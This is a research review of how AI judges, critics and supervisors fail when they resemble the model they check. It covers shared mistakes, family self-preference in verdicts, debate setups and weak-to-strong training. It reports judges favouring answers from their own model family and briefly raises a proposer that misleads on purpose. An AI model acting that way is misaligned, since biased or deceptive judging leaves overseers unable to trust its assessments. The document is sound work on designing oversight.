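Many tasks don't come with a list of options. If the answer is a number, there are so many possible wrong answers that two models would rarely give the same one by chance, so their chance agreement is roughly the product of their accuracies. For programs, it's hard to say when two mistakes are the same, so error consistency is more practical.

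It also helps to report a simpler number alongside CAPA, the share of the proposer's wrong answers that the judge also gives when it solves the problems alone. In the example, the judge gives 5 of the proposer's 20 wrong answers, or 25%. Unlike CAPA, this share also reflects the judge's general weakness, which is useful because a weak judge's mistakes matter even when its accuracy would lead us to expect them.

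### Judges accept more answers from similar models

To test whether similarity affects verdicts, Goel and colleagues had 9 models judge 39 models' answers to 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult benchmark covering 14 subjects. Each model answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in its own words. The researchers calculated accuracy and CAPA from the multiple-choice answers. The judges saw only the answers written in the models' own words, and had to accept or reject each one without a reference answer.

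The correlation between a judge's similarity to a model and the share of that model's answers it accepted averaged 0.84 across the judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Qwen2.5-7B was right less often on the multiple-choice versions (41% of the time, compared with 51% for the Llama model).

Part of the correlation arises because more accurate models give more answers that should be accepted and also tend to be more similar to capable judges. To control for accuracy, Goel and colleagues calculated partial correlations, which remove the part of each quantity that accuracy predicts and correlate what is left. These ranged from 0.35 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8B and two Gemma 2 judges, and all were statistically significant. Similarity generally mattered more for judges with fewer than 32 billion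 parameters, while the verdicts of more capable judges followed accuracy more closely.

The partial correlations may still overstate the effect. A model that picks the wrong option can write a correct answer, or the reverse, so multiple-choice accuracy is an imperfect measure of how many written answers were right. Controlling for it removes only some of the influence of accuracy, and the rest can be mistaken for an effect of similarity. Goel and colleagues also say they haven't shown that similarity causes the higher acceptance. To show that, they would need a way to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

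The overall acceptance rate also doesn't show why a judge is lenient towards similar models. The judge may share their mistakes, or it may favour the way they explain things. Having another model rewrite every answer in a neutral style might remove the effect of style, but the shared mistakes would remain. To separate the two causes, researchers need to check which of the wrong answers the judge would also have given.

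### Whether models' mistakes are converging

Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They compared 130 models from a public leaderboard, using MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models had higher average CAPA, including within individual subjects.

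Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend, since models were only slightly more similar on harder questions. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. A preliminary analysis suggested that using a different architecture, such as Mamba, might not be enough to make models more diverse.

Confidence could explain some of this. The full version of CAPA scores agreement higher when models are confident, so scores could rise as models become more confident, even if their chosen answers overlap no more than before. But Goel and colleagues found consistent trends with other similarity measures, so confidence probably isn't the whole explanation.

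The leaderboard models date from early 2025 or before, so they are a weak basis for assumptions about current ones. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence on newer models, which were asked to review recent scientific papers containing planted errors. With a one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. With detailed instructions, they found 61.3%, 53.3% and 37.3% respectively.

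Leading models from different developers can differ greatly in how many errors they find. They don't necessarily overlook different errors, because Gemini might have found only errors that GPT-5.5 also found. The effect of the instructions is a reason to measure similarity with the prompts that the judge and proposer will use.

### Estimating family preference

CAPA compares the answers that two models give, whereas family preference is about a judge's verdicts. A judge shows family preference if it judges answers from its own family more favorably than other judges do. Estimating this preference requires a crossed design, like the earlier test with judges A and B but with several families.

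Awuni and colleagues used four model families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared every pair of families' answers in both orders, for 9,312 verdicts in total. They measured a judge's support for an answer as the share of comparisons the answer won, counting a pair as half a win if the judge picked a different answer when the order was reversed.

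| Author's family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 (0.7 to 6.0) |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 (5.0 to 10.2) |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 (5.6 to 11.1) |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 (5.0 to 10.3) |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.)

The difference between a judge's support for its own family's answers and its average support for other families' answers reflects answer quality as well as bias. Across the four families, this difference had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of the answers. The Qwen judge looks very biased by this measure because it gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support and the other families' answers an average of 46.0%. The Yi judge looks unbiased, with 49.7% for Yi's answers and an average of 50.1% for the others. But every other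 judge also gave more support to Qwen's answers than to Yi's, so the Qwen judge's preference was partly deserved, and the weakness of Yi's answers hid the Yi judge's bias.

A simple model shows why the comparison in the table avoids the problem. Write

support = 0.5 + b + g

where *b* is the quality of the author's family and *g* is the extra support that a particular judge gives that family. Comparing two authors before one judge mixes differences in *b* with differences in *g*. Comparing two judges of the same author cancels *b* and leaves only *g*.

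#### Fixed effects for judge and author

A judge that accepts or rejects single answers can also be lenient towards everyone, which isn't possible when every comparison has to share out one win. The estimate then needs a separate constant for each judge as well as for each author. These constants are called fixed effects:

log-odds of acceptance = judge's constant + author's constant + β × (1 if they share a family, otherwise 0)

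The log-odds is the logarithm of the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection. The judge's constant accounts for its general leniency, and the author's constant accounts for the quality of its answers, so β measures the family preference. Fitting the equation only to wrong answers gives the effect of family preference on false positives, which usually matters most when choosing a judge for oversight.

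Awuni and colleagues estimated β at 0.298 for their paired comparisons, using fixed effects and controls for quality, style and length. Sharing a family with the judge therefore multiplied an answer's odds of winning by 1.35 (*e*^0.298). An answer with a 50% chance of winning under an unrelated judge would have a 57% chance under a related one. If the same coefficient applied to false positives, a rate of 30% would rise to about 37%. This is only an illustration, because their prompts were open-ended and they didn't test mathematics or code, where answers can be checked.

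#### How robust the estimate is

Without controls, β was 0.270, so differences in measured quality don't seem to explain the preference. As an independent check, people compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing who wrote them. On 248 pairs where two annotators agreed and the model verdicts were available, β was 0.370 before adding the human verdicts to the equation and 0.382 after. The human verdicts are a rough measure of quality, though, since the two annotators agreed on only 266 of the 400 pairs.

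The size of the effect also depended on the models. The difference averaged 6.7 points over the four families, but 3.7 without the Qwen judge. Position bias may have hidden some family preference. When the answers were swapped, the judges changed their choice in 55.4% of cases, and the Gemma judge did so in 78.8%. Counting these cases as ties prevents a preference for the first answer from looking like a preference for a family, but it also discards any family preference in them. A judge of two-sided debates can have the same bias, so it should see each debate in both orders.

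The probabilities a judge assigns to an answer's text are another measure of similarity. On average, judges gave each token (a short piece of text) about twice the probability if the answer came from their own family. Adding this measure to the equation removed much of the effect, but that doesn't prove that familiar text causes the preference, since the same feature of an answer could make it both more predictable and more appealing. Still, if a judge's weights are public, comparing these probabilities across possible authors is a quick way to find judge-author pairs that need closer testing.

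### Family preference measured against human scores

Spiliopoulou and colleagues measured self-preference with an equation that uses human ratings to represent answer quality. The equation also has a coefficient *d* for family preference, which applies when the answer comes from a different model in the judge's family. The full equation includes a constant for each of six qualities that the judges rated, such as helpfulness and factual correctness. Three people rated each answer on each quality.

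The coefficient *d* was positive for the Claude and GPT judges, which scored models from their own family higher than the human ratings predicted. The Llama and Mistral judges showed no such preference. Awuni and colleagues found a preference in a newer Llama judge, but it was the smallest of the four they measured, so the two results don't differ much. The two studies also used different models and tasks.

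These biases are small in absolute terms. Most average scores were between 0.90 and 1.0, and Spiliopoulou and colleagues describe their judges' self-preference as comparable to a score difference of 0.02. A bias of this size could still reverse the ranking of two good models. For a judge that accepts or rejects answers, the bias would matter mainly for answers near the cut-off.

The human ratings are the main weakness. The raters' average agreement was low after correcting for chance (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement), although most answers had similarly high scores, which tends to lower that figure. If models detect strengths that people overlook, a deserved preference could look like bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using scores from other families' models instead of human ratings and got similar results.

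If a bias is stable, one suggestion is to subtract it from the judge's scores. This corrects the average score, but it can't help the judge recognise the particular mistakes it shares with a related model.

### An audit that found no family preference

The study of peer reviewers suggests the opposite. Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and collected reviews from twelve AI systems. Three judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, then decided whether each review had found each error. Eight of the systems each used models from only one of the judges' families, so the related judge can be compared with the other two on the same reviews.

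On average, related judges credited 1.37 percentage points fewer detections than the unrelated judges in astrophysics (95% interval 0.39 to 2.41 fewer) and 0.17 points fewer in machine learning, where the difference was consistent with zero.

Zubeldia and colleagues also looked at cases where only one of the three judges said that a review had found the error. If family made no difference, that judge would be the related one about a third of the time. It was the related one in 16.9% of 65 cases in astrophysics and 24.3% of 70 in machine learning. The second figure could be below a third by chance, but neither suggests favouritism.

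The judges' task probably explains much of the contrast with the earlier studies. The judges had a record of each planted error and only had to decide whether the review mentioned it. All three agreed on 93.5% of these decisions, which left little room for family preference. Different judges agreed much less when they assessed general criticisms of the original papers without a record. The correlations between their verdicts were 0.32 to 0.58, compared with at least 0.90 when they had the record. The test for family preference covered only the task with the record.

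The comparison also can't detect leniency that all three judges share. A person checked 132 of the panel's decisions on one paper and disagreed with five, all of which had credited a detection. Replacing one of these judges with another might not have corrected those mistakes.

The audit suggests that a judge's model family matters less when the judge has something definite to check, such as a reference solution or a list of requirements. A critic that points out a specific flaw gives the judge something slightly more definite to check, but the judge still has to decide whether the flaw is real, which the peer-review judges didn't have to do.

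### From single answers to debates

In all of these studies, the judges assessed text that nobody had challenged or defended. CAPA also compares the answers models give before hearing any arguments. If a judge and a proposer share a mistake, a critic might correct the judge, or the judge might dismiss the objection because it finds the same faulty step convincing. A similarity score can't predict which will happen. Goel and colleagues suggest studying debate in future work, which they say would require a way to compare models' free-form reasoning.

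Family preference is also harder to predict in a debate. If the proposer and critic both come from the judge's family, the judge may be inclined to trust both the answer and the objection to it, and the two tendencies may not cancel out.

A developer can check this by extending the pilot test of the critic. The judge first solves each problem alone. The developer then groups the proposer's wrong answers by whether the judge made the same mistake, made a different one, or was right. Comparing the false-positive rates in each group, with and without the critique, shows whether the critic can correct mistakes that the judge shares with the proposer.

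The first group may be small. In the four-option example, only 5 of every 100 questions produced the same mistake, so finding 50 such cases would take about 1,000 questions. It takes less compute to have both models solve a large set of problems with known answers first, and then run critiques only on the problems the proposer got wrong.

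## Choosing between a judge from the same family and one from another

The largest study of models checking each other's answers suggests that a judge from another family accepts fewer of a model's mistakes. There is much less evidence for setups that include a critic or debater, and some of it favours a related model. An unrelated judge is worth trying first, unless it is clearly less capable than a related one.

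### Checking answers within and across families

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models solved problems from nine benchmarks covering mathematics, Sudoku, logical formulas, matrix multiplication, common sense and specialist knowledge. They then judged their own solutions, those of other models in their family and those of models from other families. The judge, called a verifier in the paper, saw a problem and a solution but no critique, reasoned step by step and labelled the solution correct or incorrect.

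On average, checking helped least when models judged their own solutions, slightly more when they judged solutions from other models in their family, and most when they judged solutions from other families. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong solutions from themselves and from models in their family, but slightly fewer from other families.

#### Verifier gain

Lu and colleagues compared pairings by verifier gain. Suppose a proposer keeps attempting a problem until the judge accepts a solution. Verifier gain estimates how much more often the accepted solution is right than a single attempt would be:

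verifier gain = precision − proposer's accuracy

Precision is the share of accepted solutions that are right. If A is the proposer's accuracy, R the share of right solutions that the judge accepts and F its false-positive rate, then

precision = A × R / (A × R + (1 − A) × F)

The judge in the earlier scoring example accepted 54 of 60 right answers and 20 of 40 wrong ones, so its precision is 54 / 74, or 73%, and its gain is 13 percentage points. A stricter judge might accept only 36 of the right answers and 4 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is lower (72% instead of 74%), but its precision is 90% and its gain is 30 points. The proposer then needs an average of 2.5 attempts per accepted answer instead of 1.4.

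The formula overstates the benefit when some problems are harder than others. Suppose the same proposer always solves half of the problems and solves each of the others 20% of the time. The first judge can't improve accuracy on the easy half. On the hard half, 31% of the solutions it accepts are right, so overall accuracy rises from 60% to about 66%, rather than the 73% the formula predicts. Lu and colleagues compared predicted with measured gains for 144 pairs of models, and the two matched more closely with ten attempts than with three. Verifier gain is therefore reasonable for ranking judges, but it predicts the size of the improvement poorly.

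#### Similar solutions

Lu and colleagues also converted the solutions of 12 models into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content, and measured how close each pair of models' solutions were on average. The closer the judge's solutions were to the proposer's, the more of the proposer's wrong solutions the judge accepted, both within and across families. Across families, verifier gain fell as similarity rose, but within families the gain was too small to show a clear trend. The results were much the same when they measured similarity by the probability the judge assigned to the proposer's text.

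CAPA compares the answers that models choose, whereas embeddings also pick up wording and layout. The correlation could therefore come from shared mistakes or from the judge's preference for familiar explanations. In either case, a judge that solves problems differently seems safer.

#### Strong models checking themselves

The strongest reasoning models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, gained almost nothing from judging their own solutions. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models had already checked their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already corrected the errors it can recognise, most of the errors left are ones it can't. But writing "wait" doesn't prove that a model checked anything, so this explanation is plausible but not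 established.

Part of the pattern also has a simpler explanation, which is that Qwen3 and DeepSeek were the most accurate families, so when they judged other families they were mostly judging weaker models, which leave more mistakes to find. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones, whoever wrote them. Keeping only the solutions it accepts raises accuracy by 25 points if the proposer is right half the time, but by only 6 points if the proposer is right 90% of the time. The averages for self-checking and cross-family checking therefore differ partly because the proposers differ. Comparing false-positive rates removes this effect, but a stronger model's mistakes also tend to be harder to spot. A crossed test, which keeps the proposer and changes the judge, avoids both problems.

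#### What counted as a family

Lu and colleagues, like Wang, count Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, and their "DeepSeek" models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its own R1 model. As a result, in half of the 108 cross-family pairs in the similarity analysis, both models came from Qwen. The study shows that differences between models matter, but it provides less evidence about the benefit of using a model from a different developer.

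Checking helped most on mathematics, Sudoku and logical formulas, where testing a solution can be easier than finding one. It helped less on factual questions, because a judge that doesn't know a fact can't check it. A judge from another family could help there if it knew different facts.

### Experiments that change the family of one participant

Few experiments keep a debate or critique fixed and replace one participant with a model from another family. None seems to have compared equally capable judges from several families on the same debates. Carro and colleagues showed debates between Claude models to judges from several developers, but those judges also differed in ability.

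#### A different judge for the same evidence

The closest test is a fact-checking study, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), which gave models 300 claims with a fixed set of evidence for each. Two models quoted passages for or against a claim. A third, the auditor, did most of what a judge does, although it saw no arguments. It read the quotations without knowing which side had offered them and decided what each one established. A program then turned these decisions into a verdict, or abstained if no quotation had passed the audit.

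Pavlíček and colleagues had Qwen3.5-27B choose the quotations and used either the same model or Gemma 4 31B as the auditor. The system gave the right verdict on 156 claims with the Qwen auditor and 164 with Gemma, a difference of 2.7 percentage points (95% interval −1.3 to 6.7). When it did reach a verdict, it was right 79% of the time with Qwen and 77% with Gemma.

Pavlíček and colleagues expected the Gemma auditor to avoid more of Qwen's mistakes. They tested this on the claims that Qwen3.5-27B got wrong when it judged the evidence alone. When the system reached a verdict on these claims, it was wrong in 24 of 52 cases with the Qwen auditor and 32 of 59 with the Gemma auditor. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that an auditor from another family is more independent.

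On this task, how much evidence a model required before accepting a claim mattered more than which family it came from. As single judges, Gemma and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model had an error consistency of 0.78, compared with 0.52 for the 27-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Qwen models. For example, one claim named two men who had gone to prison for throwing bacon at a mosque, but the evidence described the crime and the sentence without giving names. The smaller Qwen model accepted the claim, while the larger Qwen model and Gemma both judged that there wasn't enough information.

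The experiment tested only one change of family, and its 300 claims were too few to reliably detect a difference smaller than about six points. The models ran in a compressed form with their reasoning switched off, and the researchers had developed the single-judge prompt on the smaller Qwen model. Still, the result is a reason not to choose a judge by its developer alone. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) gives another, since judges from other developers accepted most of the false answers of three kinds when a tool had worded its results misleadingly.

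#### A different critic for the same work

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared critics from different model families. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and talk scripts, and planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed them in new sessions, as did GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 2.5 models. The study had no judge, so it measures only what each critic found.

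Song scored the reviews by F1, which here combines the share of planted errors found with the share of objections that matched a planted error. When the critics had the same instructions, Claude scored 28.6% and GPT-5.4 scored 32.1%, which isn't a significant difference. The Gemini models scored 29.0% and 27.0%. But Claude and GPT-5.4 found partly different errors. In one set of reviews, they found 85 of the 150 errors between them, and both found only 35 of those. Two Claude reviews together found 64.

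That doesn't show that the second critic has to come from another family. On the pieces where both reviews succeeded, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors, while one GPT-5.4 review and one Claude review found 82, and the difference could be chance. GPT-5.4 may have been the better critic. The scoring could also have favoured it, because the software matched keywords against Korean descriptions of the errors, and 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in that set were in English.

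#### Other partial tests

Several other experiments come close but leave the question open:

- In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), models from other families chose better among DeepSeek-V3.2's answers than DeepSeek-V3.2 did, on all seven benchmarks. But the comparison was between a panel and a single model, so the number of judges changed too.
- In *A-ProS* (2026), three critics helped GPT-4 and GPT-5 to fix programs, and ranked in the same order for both. This suggests that a critic's skill carries over from one proposer to another. Both proposers came from OpenAI and all three critics came from elsewhere, so the experiment can't show the effect of sharing a family.
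- For *User as Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 judged answers that Gemini 3 Flash had both written and judged. The two judges agreed almost perfectly on one benchmark, and the ranking of the seven systems stayed the same on both. Those benchmarks have reference answers, which leave a judge little room for preference.
- *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) had Gemini, Claude and GPT-4.1 judge the same 20 debates. Policy debates have no answer key, so this can measure whether judges agree on the winner but not whether they are right.

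### Prompts and output formats

A judge from another family usually differs from the one it replaces in other ways too. It may be better at the task, respond differently to the same prompt, or fail to return its verdict in the format the software expects.

Elasky and colleagues tested prompts only with same-family pairings, but their results show how large these effects can be. The table gives macro-F1 on programming problems with their original judge prompt and with the simpler one.

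| Judge and material | Original prompt | Simpler prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, bare answer | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| gpt-oss-20B, bare answer | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, answer and critique | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| gpt-oss-20B, answer and critique | 0.77 | 0.71 |

With the original prompt, gpt-oss-20B looks like a much better judge of a bare answer than Qwen3.5-35B, but with the simpler prompt it is slightly worse. The two judged programs by different proposers, so the comparison between them isn't fair, but it shows that changing a single prompt can change which family seems better. The change barely affected the larger Qwen3.5-122B judge, so sensitivity to the prompt also varies within a family.

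With the simpler prompt, the software could read only 87% of gpt-oss-20B's verdicts after a full debate, down from over 99%. If unreadable verdicts are counted as errors and make up 13% of the total, a judge that is right in 80% of its readable verdicts would appear to be right only 70% of the time. Such failures are common when many models have to use the same instructions. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), ten judges read the same evidence for 293 claims. Five completed every task, and the other five each failed on up to 22.

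A fair comparison gives each judge a prompt that suits it, chosen on a separate set of answers, and reports unreadable verdicts separately. Both judges should read the same critiques and be about equally good at judging. It makes more sense to match their ability on answers from a third family and then compare them on the proposer's answers. Matching them on the proposer's answers could hide the effect of family, since a related judge that is lenient towards those answers would look like a weak judge.

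The sample also needs to be large. In the fact-checking experiment, for 13% of the claims, changing the auditor's family changed whether the system was right. At that rate, detecting a difference of three percentage points would take about 1,100 claims instead of 300.

### Advantages of a related model

No experiment has directly tested whether a judge follows a related model's reasoning more easily than an unrelated model's, for instance by giving it the same argument in a familiar and an unfamiliar style. Some results suggest that related models can make better critics.

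In Song's experiment, Claude was better than GPT-5.4 at finding errors in code Claude had written, with an F1 of 40.7% against 29.8% under the same instructions. On tutorials, GPT-5.4 did better, with 40.7% against Claude's 24.5%. Song suggests that a model may understand its own programming habits better. However, each category had only ten pieces, and Song didn't test these differences for significance.

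Song also attributed 187 of the 1,995 false alarms from critics in other families to gaps in the critic's knowledge. In 136 of those, the critic wrongly said that a feature or tool didn't exist. These counts come from a keyword search, so they are approximate. The problem seems most likely when the proposer knows about something newer than the critic's training data, and a judge with the same gap could easily believe the objection.

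*Prompt Codebooks* (2026) reports a benefit from using a critic similar to the model during training. The method improves the prompts for a model while a critic learns to assess the results. With Llama-3.1-8B as the model, average accuracy on six benchmarks was 49.4% when the critic was another Llama-3.1-8B and 46.6% when it was Qwen3-8B. The Llama critic probably didn't do better because it was more skilled, since Qwen3-8B is generally the stronger model. But this critic guides the choice of prompts and doesn't argue before a judge, so it may benefit from similarity in ways that a debate critic wouldn't.

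Two further studies found no harm from using a judge from the same family. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), a panel of models decided whether solutions to science problems relied on shortcuts such as guessing. The panel agreed with experts on 77.7% of 300 solutions when models could assess their own work, and on 75.4% when they couldn't. The difference is about seven solutions, and excluding a solution's author may also have left the panel with fewer votes. In *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 accepted fewer wrong proofs from their own families than from others. But the two sets of proofs had different authors, so the related models' errors may have been easier to see.

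These results are about as indirect as the ones that favour an unrelated model. They make it risky to assume that a critic or judge from another family will do better on every task, but they don't show that a related judge is better.

### Which roles most need to differ

In proposer–critic debate, any two of the three models can be similar, and each similarity can cause a different failure. If the critic resembles the proposer, it may miss the proposer's mistake. If the judge resembles the proposer, it may accept the mistake even after the critic objects. If the judge resembles the critic, it may follow a sound objection easily but also overlook whatever the critic overlooked.

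No experiment has varied all three pairs, so the rest of this argument is inference. It helps to write out how a wrong answer gets through. Let *m* be the share of wrong answers that the critic misses, *s* the share of those that the judge accepts, and *o* the share it accepts despite an objection. Then

false-positive rate = *m* × *s* + (1 − *m*) × *o*

Suppose the critic misses 40% of wrong answers (*m*), and the judge accepts 80% of the ones the critic misses (*s*) and 15% of the ones it objects to (*o*). The false-positive rate is then 0.32 + 0.09, or 41%. Switching to a critic from another family that misses only 30% lowers the rate to 34.5%. Keeping the original critic but switching to a judge that accepts only 70% of the missed errors lowers it to 37%. Reducing *m* lowers the false-positive rate more than reducing *s* by the same amount whenever *s* − *o* is larger than *m*, that is,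 when the judge depends heavily on the critic and the critic misses few errors.

We can estimate *s* − *o* from the results of Elasky and colleagues. Their Qwen3.5-35B judge gave the right verdict about 41 percentage points more often when the critic was right than when it was wrong, and the critics' errors were mostly missed flaws. On that estimate, if the critic missed fewer than about 40% of wrong answers, changing it would be the better choice. For gpt-oss-20B the difference was 34 points, but its critic missed more than half of the wrong programs, so improving the judge would have helped more than an equal improvement in the critic. These figures are approximate and mix right and wrong answers.

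The formula also helps explain why the auditor mattered so much in Pavlíček and colleagues' system. The auditor wasn't told what each quotation was meant to prove, so the models that chose the quotations had little influence over its decision. Two versions of the system with the same auditor reached the same verdict on 85% to 95% of claims, whichever models chose the quotations. When the same models chose the quotations but the auditors were Qwen models of different sizes, the versions agreed on 72% to 75% of claims. The choice of judge therefore needs the most care in a system like this.

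In an ordinary critique protocol, where the judge reads the critic's opinion and often adopts it, it is probably most important that the proposer and critic come from different families. Separating the judge from the proposer is the next priority, particularly if the critic misses many errors. There is least reason to separate the judge from the critic, because similarity between them could help or harm. A new critic still has to pass the pilot test.

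If a developer has models from only two families, the critic should therefore usually come from the family that didn't produce the answer. The judge must then share a family with either the proposer or the critic. The evidence doesn't favour either arrangement, so it's worth testing both on the same answers. A developer who suspects that the proposer might mislead on purpose has a separate reason to choose a judge from the critic's family.

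Two-sided debate offers less choice because both debaters are usually copies of one model, so only the judge can come from a different family. If the debaters come from two families, using a judge from a third avoids favoring either debater for belonging to the judge's own family.

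## What weak-to-strong training shows about choosing a supervisor

A model can also supervise another one without judging its answers. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker model (the supervisor) labels a set of examples, a stronger model (the student) trains on the labels, and researchers test the student on questions with known answers. The supervisor reads no arguments from the student, and the student can't influence the labels. A supervisor that makes many mistakes can still be a good choice if the student doesn't learn them, so this research can help identify which of a weak model's mistakes do lasting harm.

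### The original experiments

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this setting in 2023 in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on the small model's labels. To calculate the performance gap recovered, they used the small model's accuracy as the baseline. The ceiling was the accuracy of another copy of the larger model, trained on correct labels.

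The student nearly always did better than its supervisor, but by how much depended on the task.

| Task | Gap recovered | With a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | Falls |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Stays low |

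Putting two models of intermediate size between the supervisor and the student, each labelling examples for the next, helped in chess, where wide gaps caused the most trouble. It helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on predicting preferences. Engels and colleagues later analysed a similar chain of overseers.

One student can recover a smaller share of the gap than another and still be more accurate. In an image experiment, a supervisor with 56.6% accuracy trained two students. One reached 60.7% out of a possible 63.7%, recovering 58% of its gap. The other reached 64.2% out of a possible 74.9%, recovering only 42%.

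### Mistakes that the student copies

With unlimited labels, a student trained only to match them should copy its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this. When the student was much more capable than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the examples. On language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the performance gap, but finding that moment requires correct labels. A more practical remedy was to reward the student during training for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. For the weakest supervisor and strongest student, this raised the median gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

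Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, possibly because the mistakes were hard for them to predict. Burns and colleagues tested this idea with artificial labels. When the wrong labels were random, the student became much more accurate than the labels. When the labels were equally accurate but came from a supervisor that used a subset of the student's own internal features, the student could reproduce them exactly and barely improved on them. In the most extreme test, they added the supervisor's opinion to every question, and the student recovered an average of 0.2% of the gap, compared with about 20% on the original tasks.

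A supervisor's accuracy therefore only partly predicts how useful it is. Burns and colleagues also warn that their results may be too optimistic about human supervisors, because future models may be very good at predicting what people will say, including when people are wrong.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work this out exactly for a simple student that fits a linear function to fixed features. With mean squared error as the measure, one version of their result is

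supervisor's error = *c* + *u*

student's error = *f* + *c*

Here *c* is the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent and therefore copies, *u* is the part it can't represent, and *f* is the error the student would have if trained on correct labels. If the supervisor's error is 5 and *f* is 1, the student's error is 2 when *c* is 1, but 5 when *c* is 4, which is no better than the supervisor's. When *f* is zero, the student's gain is exactly *u*, the amount by which it still disagrees with its supervisor after training. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) had already linked the gain to this disagreement.

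Comparing the supervisors' labels with each other can't reveal *c*. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the unlabelled data and each supervisor's labels are the same, but one supervisor helps the student in the first case and harms it in the second. Choosing a supervisor therefore requires some correct labels. The number needed depends partly on how many supervisors there are, but not on how many features the student has. The theory doesn't cover full fine-tuning of a language model, where the features change too.

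### Whether the supervisor knows something different

Goel and colleagues tested whether a supervisor helps more when its mistakes differ from the student's. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained each of the 12 pairs on 15 language tasks. Before training, they used CAPA to measure how similar each supervisor and student were. They defined the gain as the student's improvement over its initial accuracy.

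Students gained more when they were less similar to their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this reflected differences in accuracy, since the correlation weakened to −0.35 after Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student. Similarity therefore accounted for about 12% of the remaining variation.

Their explanation is complementary knowledge, meaning that each model has knowledge the other lacks. To look for it, they trained another copy of each student on correct labels and sorted the test questions by whether the supervisor and this copy each answered correctly. The shares of questions in the table are calculated from the published average accuracies.

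| Supervisor | Student trained on correct labels | Share of questions | Student's accuracy after weak-to-strong training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 76% | 97% |
| Wrong | Right | 10% | 72% |
| Right | Wrong | 3% | 42% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 11% | 12% |

When only the supervisor was wrong, the student usually relied on its own knowledge and answered correctly. When both were wrong, the supervisor's labels and the student's own knowledge pointed to the same wrong answer, so the student had nothing to correct its mistake. Longer training on the same labels would only reinforce it. Goel and colleagues think the 12% could be chance, since about 11% of predictions change when a model trains on a different random half of the data.

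But chance could also explain the 42% attributed to knowledge from the supervisor. If two equally accurate copies of a student disagree on 11% of two-option questions, each is right on half of those, or 5.5% of all questions. The copies trained on correct labels got about 14% of questions wrong, so retraining one on different correct labels would fix around 40% of its mistakes without any help from a supervisor. Ruling this out would require testing a retrained copy on the questions that only the supervisor got right.

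The table also suggests that the number of mistakes a supervisor makes matters more than whether the student shares them. On questions the student could get right when trained on correct labels, its accuracy was 25 points higher when the supervisor was right than when the supervisor was wrong. On questions the student would get wrong even with correct labels, the difference was 30 points. Correcting a shared mistake therefore seems to help only slightly more than correcting one the student doesn't share. The comparison is rough because the questions a supervisor gets right are probably easier.

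The strong overall correlation is weak evidence for choosing a dissimilar supervisor, because similarity varied mostly between tasks and little between supervisor-student pairs on the same task. The experiment mainly shows which tasks benefit from this kind of training. The results also don't favour a supervisor from another family. On questions that only the supervisor got right, students were right 41% of the time with a supervisor from their own family and 43% with an unrelated one. Without phi-2, a Microsoft model that did best with all three students, the figure for unrelated supervisors is also 41%.

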